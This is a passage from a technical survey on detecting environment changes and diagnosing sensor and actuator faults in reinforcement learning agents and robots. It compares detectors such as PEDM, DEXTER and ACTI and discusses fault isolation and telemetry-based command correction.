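|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 0 to 0.3 | missed in 2 of 3 runs | missed in 2 of 3 runs |
| Smoothed returns | about 300 | 104 episodes | 52 episodes |
| Patterns of Past Rewards | 8 to 11 | 251 episodes | 262 episodes |

The smoothed returns had the shortest delays, at 52 and 104 episodes, but these are little evidence of detection. There were 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or one every 67 episodes. If these came at random, an observer would wait about 67 episodes for the next alarm even if nothing had changed. Patterns of Past Rewards had a false alarm only once in about 2,000 episodes, so its alarms within about 260 episodes of the change are much more likely to be responses to it.

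The method was sensitive to its settings. Smoothing over ten episodes instead of eight increased the delay in detecting new colours from 262 to 1,100 episodes, and smoothing over five increased it to 674. Another setting, which controls how quickly the detector discounts past fluctuations, could prevent detection altogether. The researchers explored these settings on the same three colour-change runs they report, so performance on new tasks may be worse. The method responds to sudden movements in the returns, so it may miss a slow decline, which produces hardly any fluctuation from one smoothed value to the next.

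The experiment did not include a deliberate change in a teammate's policy. Alarms raised before the researchers altered the task counted as false, but some may have been responses to real changes in what the agents were learning. A detector that monitors only the shared return cannot distinguish a new reward rule from a change in a teammate's behavior. To tell them apart, an agent would also have to test how its teammate responds to the same message in the same situation.

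## Prediction models and uncertainty estimates as change detectors

An agent with many sensors, such as a simulated runner with 17 joint and body readings, almost never meets the same state twice, so it cannot detect changes by counting transitions. It can instead learn a model that predicts its next observation, and check whether the predictions get worse. Most of the literature calls this out-of-distribution detection, because it looks for data that do not fit the training distribution.

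### From prediction to alarm

Let f(o, a) be the model's prediction of the next observation after action a. The residual is e = o′ − f(o, a). An engineer can turn it into an alarm in four steps:

1. Record the healthy machine under its usual policy and train the model on part of the recording.
2. Compute the residuals on a second part. Residuals on the training data would be too small, because a network partly memorises its examples.
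3. Estimate the covariance matrix Σ of these residuals and reduce each new residual to a single score, eᵀΣ⁻¹e, which gives noisy readings less weight.
4. Choose a threshold from the scores on a third part.

With 17 independent, normally distributed residuals, the score averages 17 with a standard deviation of 5.8. A fault that shifts one joint's residual by three standard deviations raises the average score by 9, which is only 1.5 standard deviations of the score. Combining many readings makes a fault that affects only one of them harder to detect, so testing each reading separately is also worthwhile.

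Setting the threshold at the highest score in the third part of the recording can still cause frequent false alarms. If that part has 30,000 transitions, a new healthy transition exceeds the threshold with a probability of about one in 30,000. At 50 steps a second, that means a false alarm about every ten minutes. Making false alarms rarer requires either more data or a test such as CUSUM that accumulates the scores.

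### Noise and lack of knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the world is noisy, so that the same action has different outcomes, or because the model has had too little data. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty, and more data reduces only the epistemic kind.

An ensemble of several networks can separate noise from uncertainty due to limited training data. Each network is trained on a different random sample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance. The average of the variances estimates the noise, and the variance of the means estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. Suppose five networks predict how far a robot arm will rise. For a load that was common in training, all five predict 10 centimetres with a standard deviation of 2, so the total variance is 4, all of it noise. For a new load, they predict 6, 8, 10, 12 and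 14 centimetres, each with a standard deviation of 2. The variance of these means is 8, which brings the total to 12.

Some early detectors used epistemic uncertainty alone. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier et al., 2020) measured it in the agent's value function. Ensembles gave reliable results, but randomly switching off parts of a single network, which takes less compute, did not.

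Neither kind of uncertainty depends on what the arm does next. If the motor weakens and the arm rises only 2 centimetres with a familiar load, the five networks all still predict 10, so the fault shows up only in the residual of −8 centimetres.

### PEDM

In 2021, Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, used the prediction errors of a recurrent network to detect changed dynamics. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, then combined residuals with an ensemble. Their detector, PEDM, draws several possible next states from each network's predicted distribution. As Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, write it, the score is the squared distance from the observed next state to the nearest sample:

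z = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖², over all samples ŝ from all networks

Scoring each outcome by its squared distance to the nearest sample makes the detector tolerant of noise. Suppose the arm rises 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the ensemble draws 100 samples from that distribution. If the arm rises 14 centimetres, which is rare but normal, some sample probably lies within half a centimetre and the score stays low. If it rises only 2 centimetres, the nearest sample is typically at about 5 centimetres, so the score is about 9.

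The same tolerance makes small faults hard to detect. If the arm starts to rise 8 centimetres on average, nearly every outcome is still close to a sample. A cumulative sum of the plain residuals would detect that shift in 10 to 40 commands, depending on the threshold.

In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) found that PEDM detected severe faults in CartPole better than minor ones. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen disturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With severe faults, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00, and a version with CUSUM raised the alarm within three steps on average. With minor faults, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.82.

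A detector can have a high AUROC and still fail to give a useful warning. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm to move a box, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts. They then introduced changes such as a box 20 times as heavy or one that slid across the table. The PEDM detector separated changed from unchanged steps with an average AUROC of 0.90.

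Next, they counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a dangerous drop of the box. This required 10 to 20 steps' notice on average, depending on the change. PEDM caught 65 per cent of the avoidable accidents, with a false alarm rate of 81 per cent. Many of these "false" alarms correctly detected a change that happened to do no harm, so an operator who wants to stop the arm only when it is about to drop something needs more than a change detector.

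### An unfamiliar input and a changed rule

An agent can enter a situation it never saw in training even though the environment hasn't changed, perhaps because it explored too little. This is virtual drift, a change in P(s, a), whereas a weakened motor changes P(s′ | s, a). *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) defines a transition as out of distribution if its probability P(s′ | s, a) differs from that in training.

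Ensemble disagreement and residuals together help to tell the two apart:

| | Networks agree | Networks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Small residual | No sign of a change | Unfamiliar input |
| Large residual | Probably a changed rule | Unfamiliar input, perhaps also a changed rule |

A detector that uses only inputs has no access to the residual, and this weakened detection in simulations by Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*). In Acrobot, a task with a swinging two-link arm, they multiplied every change of state by a constant factor. Three detectors that measured only how unusual states were had AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Ensemble disagreement reached 0.59, and the residual of a single network reached 0.87.

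One test delayed the observations in a lunar-landing task by up to ten steps. Each delayed observation was itself ordinary, and the best of the same three detectors scored 0.51. The residual scored 0.69, so even a detector of the right type missed much of this fault.

### Disturbances that are correlated over time

Residuals can also look normal one at a time while the sequence has changed. Dust on a camera lens, for example, distorts every image in much the same way instead of adding fresh noise to each. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests around this problem. In the simplest, the agent sees a constant value plus noise n(t). The noise is independent at first, and later each value depends on the one before, for instance as

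n(t) = 0.95·n(t−1) + ε(t)

where ε(t) is a small new random term. The overall size of the noise stays the same. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.51, and its CUSUM version reached the 200-step limit without an alarm.

For independent noise, the best prediction is always the constant, so the residual is n(t) itself. Its distribution is the same before and after the change, so a test of single residuals can do no better than chance. Accumulating the scores doesn't help, because their average also stays the same.

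Correlated noise can even shrink the residual. If a model predicts the next reading as o + a, as the cart's does, the residual contains n(t+1) − n(t). The variance of this difference falls from 2σ² to 0.1σ² once the noise is correlated, so an alarm for large residuals would be less likely to go off after the disturbance than before it. The product of successive noise values, n(t)·n(t−1), reveals the change because its average rises from 0 to 0.95σ².

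Nasvytis and colleagues' detector, DEXTER, computes many statistics over the last ten values of each reading, including correlations of this kind. It measures how easily random splits of the data isolate these statistics from those of healthy examples. In the simplest test, its AUROC was 0.89, and a version with CUSUM raised the alarm after 20 steps. When correlated noise was added to the observations in three control tasks, PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59, and DEXTER did better in 17 of 18 settings. But on the severe CartPole faults that PEDM found within three steps, DEXTER's AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.71, so neither detector can replace the other.

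### Simpler detectors with better results

More recent work has outperformed both. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) uses only the mean of an episode and a measure of the episode's similarity to the training data. It reports accuracy about 5 percentage points higher than strong earlier detectors, with about one six-hundredth of the computation.

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each task. The table shows the average AUROC and the typical computing time for some of them:

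| Detector | AUROC | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 0.04 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 2.9 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 18,439 |
| Residual of one network | 0.911 | 0.6 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 222 |
| ACTI | 0.958 | 1.7 |

PEDM performed only slightly better than a single network, so its ensemble and sampling added little here. ACTI, a new method from Mittag and colleagues, uses one network to predict the next state and another to infer the previous one. A version with only the forward network had about the same AUROC and raised alarms two steps sooner, and they recommend this simpler version.

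The improvement came mainly from how they processed the scores. They recorded the mean and spread of the score at each time step in healthy runs, then measured how far new scores deviated in either direction, so an unusually small residual also counted as evidence. They averaged these deviations over the last 20 steps. At medium severity, averaging raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but lengthened the detection delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps. ACTI's lead was largest for the weakest faults, where its AUROC was 0.923 and PEDM's was 0.827.

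Prediction errors often grow during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a benchmark compares disturbed late steps with healthy early ones, a detector can score well by responding to this growth. Eight of the 15 detectors signalled a change in runs that had none. To correct for this growth, Mittag and colleagues compared each disturbed step with the same time step in a healthy twin run. In an earlier test, this correction reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

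The new benchmark is still weighted towards easy cases. Its main ranking is based on four sudden faults, three of which only altered the recorded observations after a run, so the policy never reacted to them. When the dynamics changed gradually in the lunar-landing task, ACTI and PEDM both scored only 0.72 to 0.73. The alarm thresholds also flagged about 5 per cent of healthy steps, or 2.5 false alarms a second at 50 steps a second. ACTI's average delay of 11 steps would be longer at a threshold that kept false alarms to a rate an operator could tolerate.

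### Cameras and learned world models

If an agent predicted every pixel of its next camera image, harmless details such as flickering light would dominate the prediction error. A learned world model compresses each image into a short vector and predicts how that vector changes after an action. The agent compares this prediction with its estimate after seeing the next image. If both are normal distributions with the same spread, and the image shifts the estimate by d standard deviations, the usual measure of the difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is d²/2, or 4.5 for a shift of three standard deviations.

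Compressing observations can hide changes, because a network trained to keep what mattered in the old environment may discard a detail that matters in the new one. For their one visual task, a simplified version of the game Breakout, Mittag and colleagues used a fixed random projection to 128 numbers instead of a trained compressor. ACTI scored 0.909 on this task and PEDM 0.805, each method's lowest score across the six tasks.

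Large robot policies often do not predict the next image. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, trained a classifier on the internal activations of one such policy to predict whether a simulated attempt would fail. Before failure became practically unavoidable, the classifier's AUROC was 0.71. At one threshold, it gave timely warning of 88 per cent of failures but also raised alarms in 64 per cent of successful attempts. A stricter threshold reduced these figures to 33 and 14 per cent. The policy failed in nearly half of all attempts on its standard tasks without any deliberate change to the environment, so such a warning is not evidence that the environment has changed.

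### The Composite Drift Index

A detector can also combine several indirect signs. Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, propose an index for agents that manage mobile networks:

D = ⅓·D_KPI + ⅓·D_SA + ⅓·I·D_U

- D_KPI is the distance of performance indicators k, such as throughput and delay, from their reference mean μ. It equals √((k − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(k − μ)), rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
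- D_SA measures how far the current frequencies of states and actions differ from the reference frequencies. It is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are equal.
- D_U is the change in the policy network's average uncertainty, also rescaled. The switch I is 1 at regular intervals and whenever D_KPI or D_SA exceeds its own threshold, and 0 otherwise.

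The uncertainty comes from evidential learning, which needs only one network. For each of K actions, the network outputs an amount of evidence αᵢ, which is always above 1. The probability of an action is αᵢ/S, where S is the total evidence, and the uncertainty is K/S. With three actions, evidence of (40, 40, 20) and evidence of (2.4, 2.4, 1.2) give the same probabilities (0.4, 0.4 and 0.2), but the uncertainty is 0.03 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

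Ameur and colleagues tested the index on a simulated network in which an agent divides radio capacity among three services: urgent low-latency traffic, large numbers of connected devices, and mobile broadband. After a sudden and lasting change, the index soon crossed its threshold with all three learning algorithms tested. Its detection accuracy was 0.906. Three baselines adapted from other fields scored 0.698 by monitoring falling returns, 0.722 by monitoring errors in predicting the agent's actions, and 0.812 by monitoring the errors of a dynamics model like Haider and colleagues'.

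The paper's reported accuracy gain of "up to 23.4%" does not follow from those scores, whose largest gap is 20.8 percentage points, or 30 per cent of the lower score. A more serious problem is that the uncertainty term estimates noise in the outcomes rather than missing knowledge. Capacity is continuous, so K/S does not apply, and the experiment instead used β/(α − 1), which the paper describes as an expected variance. A measure of missing knowledge would also have to divide by ν, the network's evidence about the mean. The term may still rise in new conditions, but the experiment is weak evidence that epistemic uncertainty works as an alarm.

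Weighting the three terms equally assumes that they are equally informative and vary on the same scale. A change that moves only one term from 0 to 1 raises the index by just 1/3, which may not be enough for an alarm. Ameur and colleagues found that D_SA had the highest correlation with the index, 0.81, and took this as evidence that most drift arises from states and actions. But D_SA is also the term most correlated with the other two. If all three varied equally, those correlations alone would give D_SA a correlation of 0.83 with the index.

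D_SA and K/S depend on what the agent encounters and does, and D_KPI depends on results. None of these terms compares the next state with a prediction. All three may hardly change if feedback compensates for a weakening part.

The method takes its reference data from the end of training, so it assumes that deployment begins under the same conditions and that the data cover ordinary variation, such as changes in traffic over a full week. After each check without an alarm, it updates the reference with current data. This can hide slow wear, just as comparing each reading with the previous day's average can.

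### When learning moves the reference

An agent that improves its policy can raise every term of the index even if the environment has not changed. It visits different states, its network's uncertainty changes, and its performance moves away from the old mean. D_KPI rises as much when performance improves as when it deteriorates. If an agent in a fixed situation used to choose two actions equally often and learns to choose the better one 80 per cent of the time, D_SA alone rises from 0 to 0.23.

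Residuals are less vulnerable to policy changes, for the same reason as transition counts, but only if the model takes the action as an input. Otherwise the model averages over the old policy's choices. Even with the action as an input, a new policy may lead to states where the model had little training data, and the residuals there will grow. Haider, Nasvytis, Mittag and their colleagues tested detectors on policies that had finished training, so they did not measure how many false alarms a learning agent would cause.

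Continuously retraining the model removes these false alarms but can also remove real ones. Suppose a fault shifts the residual by one standard deviation, and a CUSUM test monitors the residual with allowance k = 0.5 and threshold h = 5. With a fixed model, the sum rises by 0.5 per step on average and reaches 5 after ten steps. If the model corrects 20 per cent of its error at every step, the mean residual falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51, and the sum peaks at about 1. If it corrects 2 per cent per step, the sum still reaches 5 after about 13 steps.

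The simplest remedy is to keep two models. The agent plans with one, which keeps learning, and uses a frozen copy only to detect changes. The detector can also ignore residuals on inputs where the members of a frozen ensemble disagree, because these residuals may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than a change in the environment. This reduces false alarms after a policy update, but it leaves few residuals to test if the new policy avoids the states the old policy visited.

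If an update to the agent changes its normal level of prediction error, the engineer needs to record a new reference just after the update. Any fault that began at the same time would then be recorded as normal. To catch such a fault, the engineer can keep the old recordings and test the new model's predictions on them. If the model predicts old transitions poorly but new ones accurately for similar states and actions, the dynamics have probably changed. If the old and new data do not overlap, the engineer can run the old policy for a few episodes and compare the results with the old reference, though the agent will lose some reward.

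## Identifying worn or failing sensors and actuators

An alarm means that something has changed, but a technician needs to know which part to replace. The agent also needs to know which part is at fault, because a response that suits a weak motor can be wrong for a faulty sensor. Control engineers call this diagnosis fault isolation and have worked on it for more than fifty years. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered statistical tests on prediction errors and filters that respond to particular failures.

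Isolating a fault requires redundancy, which means at least two independent ways of finding the same quantity. A second sensor provides this redundancy but adds cost and weight. Analytical redundancy instead uses a model to calculate a sensor's expected reading from the commands and the other sensors' readings. *Sensor Failure Detection for Jet Engines* (Merrill, 1988) surveys its use in making engine control more reliable.

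### A weak motor and a sensor that under-reads

Suppose a cart's motor has effectiveness g, so that s′ = s + g·u, and its position sensor reads a fraction c of the true position, so that o = c·s. Then

o′ = o + c·g·u

The readings depend only on the product c·g. A motor at 80 per cent with a perfect sensor therefore produces the same data as a healthy motor with a sensor that reads 80 per cent of the true distance. Collecting more data of this kind does not help distinguish the two faults.

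Yet the two faults have different effects. Feedback still brings the cart with the weak motor to its target. If the target is 1 metre from the start, the cart with the faulty sensor stops at 1.25 metres, where its sensor reads 1. Raising every command by a quarter would restore the speed of the cart with the weak motor, but the cart with the faulty sensor would still stop at 1.25 metres, only sooner.

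A camera that measures the movement independently separates the two faults. The table shows the values in centimetres for a command of 10:

| | Healthy | Weak motor | Sensor under-reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from the command | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Position sensor | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Camera | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The camera does not have to be very accurate. If its error has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, each command adds an average of 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds for the true explanation. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, four commands typically bring the odds to about 3,000 to 1.

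A known load can replace the camera. If a slope moves the cart 5 centimetres per step with the motor off, a perfect sensor reads 5 centimetres and the faulty one reads 4. The motor's condition does not affect either reading.

*Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification for Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (2025) proposes to distinguish sensor faults from actuator faults by the ratio of the actual to the predicted effect. In its example, an actuator moves a spacecraft 0.15 units instead of 0.1, which raises the ratio above 1, while a degraded sensor lowers it to 0.7. The ratio separates these faults only because the actuator overshoots. By the paper's formulas, an actuator that delivered 70 per cent of the commanded movement would also give a ratio of 0.7.

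### The pattern of residuals

The three values in the table give three residuals, one for each pair. In the terms of *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020), a residual is sensitive to a fault if the fault makes it differ from zero. One fault is isolable from another if some residual is sensitive to the first but not to the second. A fault signature matrix lists all the sensitivities:

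| Residual | Weak motor | Faulty position sensor | Faulty camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position sensor minus prediction | yes | yes | no |
| Camera minus prediction | yes | no | yes |
| Position sensor minus camera | no | yes | yes |

Real residuals are never exactly zero, so the detector records which ones exceed a threshold and finds the column that matches, as *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) describes. Here all three columns differ, so the pattern identifies the fault. With only the first row, the motor and the position sensor would have the same column. The second row is unaffected by position sensor faults because it doesn't use that sensor. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) shows that leaving a sensor out is a general requirement for removing the effect of an arbitrary error in it.

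Engineers can work out such a matrix before they build the machine. As *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) explains, they only need to know which variables appear in which equations, not the parameter values. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) gives the example of three water tanks with six possible faults and three residuals. Three yes-or-no residuals have only seven patterns in which at least one exceeds its threshold. A seven-joint arm has 14 possible faults if each motor and each joint sensor can fail, so it needs at least four residuals to tell them apart.

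Two simultaneous faults can make a working part appear faulty. Suppose the cart's motor moves it 25 per cent too far and its position sensor reads 80 per cent of the true distance. After a command of 10 centimetres, the cart moves 12.5 centimetres and the sensor shows 10. The first residual is zero and the other two are not, so the matrix indicates a camera fault, even though the camera is the only part working correctly. *A Data-driven Approach to Actuator and Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation and Estimation* (2016) uses similar residuals, each insensitive to one fault, and states that its method cannot handle simultaneous actuator and sensor faults.

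*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) proves more generally that no weighting of the measurements can isolate a fault in a given state if the fault can change them in a way that other faults could also produce. This condition depends on the state, so a fault may be isolable in one position of an arm but not in another.

### Encoders, motors and bent links

*AI Space Cortex* (Touma, Daş and colleagues, 2025) applied fault isolation to a real seven-joint arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, part of a testbed that imitates a lander collecting samples on an icy moon. The diagnosis system, MONSID, receives the commanded joint angles, the readings of the encoders (the sensors that measure joint angles), the joint velocities, and the position of the arm's tip as measured by a camera. It calculates forwards from the commands to the tip position and backwards from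 the measurements to the commands. This produces several values for each quantity, and MONSID reports a fault when they disagree by too much for too long.

An ambiguity group is a set of faults that the system cannot tell apart. On this arm, each encoder is in its own group, so MONSID should be able to distinguish a faulty encoder from a faulty motor. A motor and its command share a group, and so do the arm's geometry and the camera measurement, so a bent link looks the same as a misaligned camera. More sensors could split these groups, but the researchers could use only those already on the arm.

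Touma and colleagues added artificial biases to several encoders. In the run they present, MONSID correctly identified the encoder of the sixth joint shortly after the bias began. They write that their experiments verified that MONSID can separate encoder faults from motor faults. But encoder biases were the only faults they injected on the testbed, so the experiments don't show whether MONSID would correctly identify a weak motor.

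### Learning from an expert's answers

When there is no good model of the machine, a program can learn which readings indicate a broken part. An expert then has to tell it which parts are broken, and the expert's time is expensive. In *Towards XCSF-based Identification of Physical Disturbances*, Görlich-Bucher and Hähner (2022) tried to reduce the number of questions the expert has to answer. They used XCSF, a relative of XCS that predicts a number and learns from correct answers instead of rewards.

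The simulated factory had five identical machines. The voltage, rotation, pressure and vibration readings came from 672 records, each running from a machine's installation to its breakdown. When one record ended, another took its place. The human expert was also simulated and never made a mistake. XCSF queried the expert only when the rules that matched the current readings had, on average, matched fewer than three times before. It also cached earlier answers and reused them for similar readings.

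One version received four additional yes-or-no signals, which the researchers call triggers:

- The factory's total output is too low.
- The machine's own output is too low.
- A worker has reported a problem.
- The readings look abnormal compared with the early life of machines that later broke down.

The results are averages over 30 runs of about 50,000 steps:

| Version | Mean error | Calls to the expert |
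|---|---|---|
| Correct answer at every step | 0.023 | every step |
| Limited questions | 0.070 | 247 |
| Limited questions, with triggers | 0.108 | 1,597 |

Low output from a machine is close to a direct sign that it has broken down, but Görlich-Bucher and Hähner suggest that the increase from four inputs to eight outweighed the benefit of the triggers. With their settings, a new rule ignores any one trigger with a probability of 0.33, so only about 1 per cent of new rules ignore all four. When a trigger switches, many of the experienced rules stop matching, and XCSF has to query again. The total-output trigger makes this worse because one broken machine switches it on for all five machines.

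The cache may have caused some of the errors. It compares only the four readings, not the triggers, so it can return an old "healthy" answer for a machine whose triggers now indicate a failure. The researchers did not test the triggers one at a time, so the experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed.

The paper calls the differences significant but reports a p-value of 0.99 for every comparison, far above its threshold of 0.05, so the tests do not support its conclusions. The ranking is probably still right, because the mean errors of the two limited versions differ by about seven standard errors if the spreads in the table are standard deviations. The paper also states that the version without triggers needed more calls, but its table shows the opposite.

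Mean error is also a poor measure of how many breakdowns the learner detects, because nearly all the readings come from healthy machines. If one reading in 50 came from a broken machine, a program that always output "healthy" would have a mean error of only 0.02. Error peaked periodically in all three versions, and Görlich-Bucher and Hähner suspect that the rarity of failures and the order of the data caused the peaks.

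They also warn that drift can go unnoticed because XCSF stops querying the expert once its rules have enough experience. If the hardware then changes slightly, XCSF's predictions can get worse with no correct answers to compare them against. They suggest querying the expert again about rules that have reached a certain age. This could take many queries, perhaps 4,000 over 50,000 steps if each of up to 800 rules is checked every 10,000 steps, although one answer can update several rules at once.

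### Estimating each joint's health from its movement

In a simulator, researchers choose the faults themselves, so they know the correct diagnosis. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe a robot's condition by a list h of the actuator effectiveness of each joint. A network called HealthNet learns to estimate h from the last ten steps of observations and actions. The policy receives the estimates as extra inputs and can learn to shift effort to healthier joints.

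The method resembles rapid motor adaptation, but each of its estimates has a physical meaning that a technician could also use. On a simulated four-legged robot walking on flat ground, the method earned an average return of 36.1. A policy trained on healthy joints earned 12.4, and one trained with the same faults but without health estimates earned 18.2. In a cube-stacking task with a robot arm, the success rates were, in the same order, 27.4, 12.2 and 11.1 per cent. Replacing the separate joint estimates with one number for the whole robot reduced performance to 82 per cent of the full method's, so it helps to know which joint is weak.

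All of this took place in simulation. The paper plots the estimates for three joints of one robot but gives no overall figure for their accuracy. In the simplest case, accuracy depends on how much the joint moves. If each movement has noise with standard deviation σ, an estimate of effectiveness from n commands of size u has a standard error of σ/(u√n). With σ = 2 centimetres, the standard error is 0.06 for ten commands of 10 centimetres. For ten commands of 1 centimetre it is 0.63, which is too large for the estimate to be useful, and if the policy never moves the joint, the motor's effectiveness can't be estimated at all.

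HealthNet was also trained only on weak actuators. It would probably mistake an under-reading joint sensor for a weak motor, for the same reason that the cart's readings are ambiguous. Zhang, Wang and Zuo leave combined sensor and actuator faults to future work.

In some of the tasks, the simulated fault also differs from a real weak motor. The policies for the legged robots command target angles, and the simulator moves each target closer to the joint's default position. A real weak motor with position feedback would still drive the joint toward the original target, but the joint would get there more slowly or sag under load.

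Simulated sensors can make a fault look easier to identify than it is. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tested whether joint signals reveal when a robot has failed a task but recorded a success. In one part of an object-transfer task, the average signal was 0.8598 for true successes and 0.8608 for false ones. This difference of 0.001 was almost one standard deviation because the simulated signals hardly varied. If a real sensor's error varied by 0.01 from one episode to the next, the same difference would be only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper calls the apparent separation an artefact of simulation.

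### Fault estimates on real robots

*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimator on a real four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The estimator takes a short history of observations and gives the probability that each of the 12 leg joints is faulty. In a test that introduced a different fault every second, it settled on the correct joint within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps. The policy uses this estimate to change the robot's gait and avoid leaning on the damaged leg.

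In simulation with one motor completely dead, the robot stayed upright in 80.8 per cent of trials when the leg policy had a fault estimate, compared with 52.5 per cent when it did not. The real robot was tested on picking up an object and placing it on a table. Over 180 trials with one faulty joint each, it stayed upright in 164 and completed the task in 139. The physical trials did not include a version without the estimator, so the simulation is the better evidence that knowing which joint is faulty helps.

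A joint was locked in 60 of the physical trials, one third of the total, although the network had trained only on weak motors. The robot completed 39 of the 60. It can stay upright without a correct diagnosis, however, and the paper does not report how the estimator classified locked joints. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (2026) distinguishes a locked joint, such as one with a jammed transmission, from a joint without power, which swings freely under gravity. Neither joint moves on command if nothing pushes on it, but only the unpowered joint gives way under a load. Motor current can also distinguish them, because a motor pushing against a jam draws a high current and a dead motor draws none.

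Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, use the diagnosis to choose between separately trained policies. Their robot had one policy for healthy legs and three for different leg failures, and they demonstrated it on rocky ground with a hind leg switched off. The list of faults has to be short because each policy learns only from robots with its own fault, and training used about 4,096 simulated robots per fault. Covering the healthy state, each single-joint fault and each pair of faults across 12 joints would take 79 policies and over 320,000 simulated robots. A network that must choose from a fixed list also cannot correctly identify a fault missing from that list.

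### Correcting commands from temperature, current and voltage

Sagar and Senanayake's method, TeAR, monitors the motor's condition instead of its movement. It uses the temperature, current and supply voltage readings (telemetry) that most servo motors already report. A small network takes these readings and the frozen policy's command, then scales and shifts the command before it reaches the controller. When all the readings are normal, the command passes through unchanged.

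TeAR learns from an assumed relation between telemetry and motor capacity. At 59°C, for example, the assumed capacity is 52.5 per cent. TeAR is therefore trained to raise a command of 0.4 to 0.76, which restores the intended effect. A command of 0.8 would have to be raised to 1.52, but commands cannot exceed 1, so the motor delivers only 0.525.

TeAR raised average success under stress in all 18 simulated combinations of policy and task, by 4.3 to 44.8 percentage points. It did worse in some individual conditions. For example, one lifting policy's success rate fell from 45 to 40 per cent under low voltage.

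These simulations used the same capacity curves as TeAR's training. In a harder test with eight sets of different curves, TeAR succeeded in 31.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 25.6 per cent without correction and 30.6 per cent with a simple formula that divides each command by the assumed capacity. The 95 per cent intervals for TeAR's advantage run from −0.1 to 11.2 percentage points over no correction and from −3.3 to 6.1 points over the formula. There is therefore little evidence that TeAR is better than the formula when the assumed curves are wrong.

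On the heated physical arm described earlier, TeAR raised successful lifts from 15 to 17 out of 20 when the shoulder was hot, and from 14 to 17 when the wrist was hot too. These five extra successes in 40 attempts could be due to chance. The physical test also covered only heat, not changes in current or voltage.

Temperature was the most useful of the three signals. Across ten combinations in simulation, success averaged 32.3 per cent with all three signals, 28.3 with temperature alone and 18.6 without temperature. But five of the seven stress conditions included heat, so the choice of conditions partly explains this result. Measuring movement can be nearly as effective. In the earlier comparison, TeAR gained 18.3 points, and an adaptive controller given the simulator's true response to each command gained 15.5.

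### Faults that telemetry misses

Sagar and Senanayake acknowledge that telemetry does not directly show how the joint will move. For example, if worn gear teeth have 2 degrees of play between them (backlash), the motor turns 2 degrees after each reversal before the joint follows. The motor may still be cool, with normal current and voltage, in which case TeAR leaves the command unchanged. Telemetry also does not show a loose mount, because every joint moves as commanded even though the whole arm has tilted.

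Different faults can be separated by when the error appears and which measurements disagree:

| Fault | Error in movement | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Hot motor | On every movement until the motor cools | High temperature |
| Stiff bearing | On every movement, mostly under load | High current for the same movement |
| Backlash | Just after the joint reverses | Often normal |
| Loose mount | Camera disagrees with the joint sensors | Normal |

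An encoder on the motor side of the gears can't detect backlash, because the motor still turns as commanded. A second encoder on the joint side, or a camera, would reveal it. The robot needs another reference, such as a mark on the table that is also in the camera's view, to tell a loose mount from a displaced camera.

### Heat and lasting wear

An estimate of a motor's effectiveness from its movement does not reveal whether the cause is heat or wear. As a simple model, let

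g = w·k(T)

where k(T) is the effect of temperature, equal to 1 when the motor is cool, and w is its lasting condition. Suppose a new motor has an effectiveness of 1.0 when cool and 0.8 at 60°C. A year later, it measures 0.72 at 60°C. Heat explains a factor of 0.8, so w = 0.72/0.8 = 0.9, and the motor has lost 10 per cent of its effect permanently. Without the temperature reading, an engineer might blame all 28 per cent on wear and replace the motor too early.

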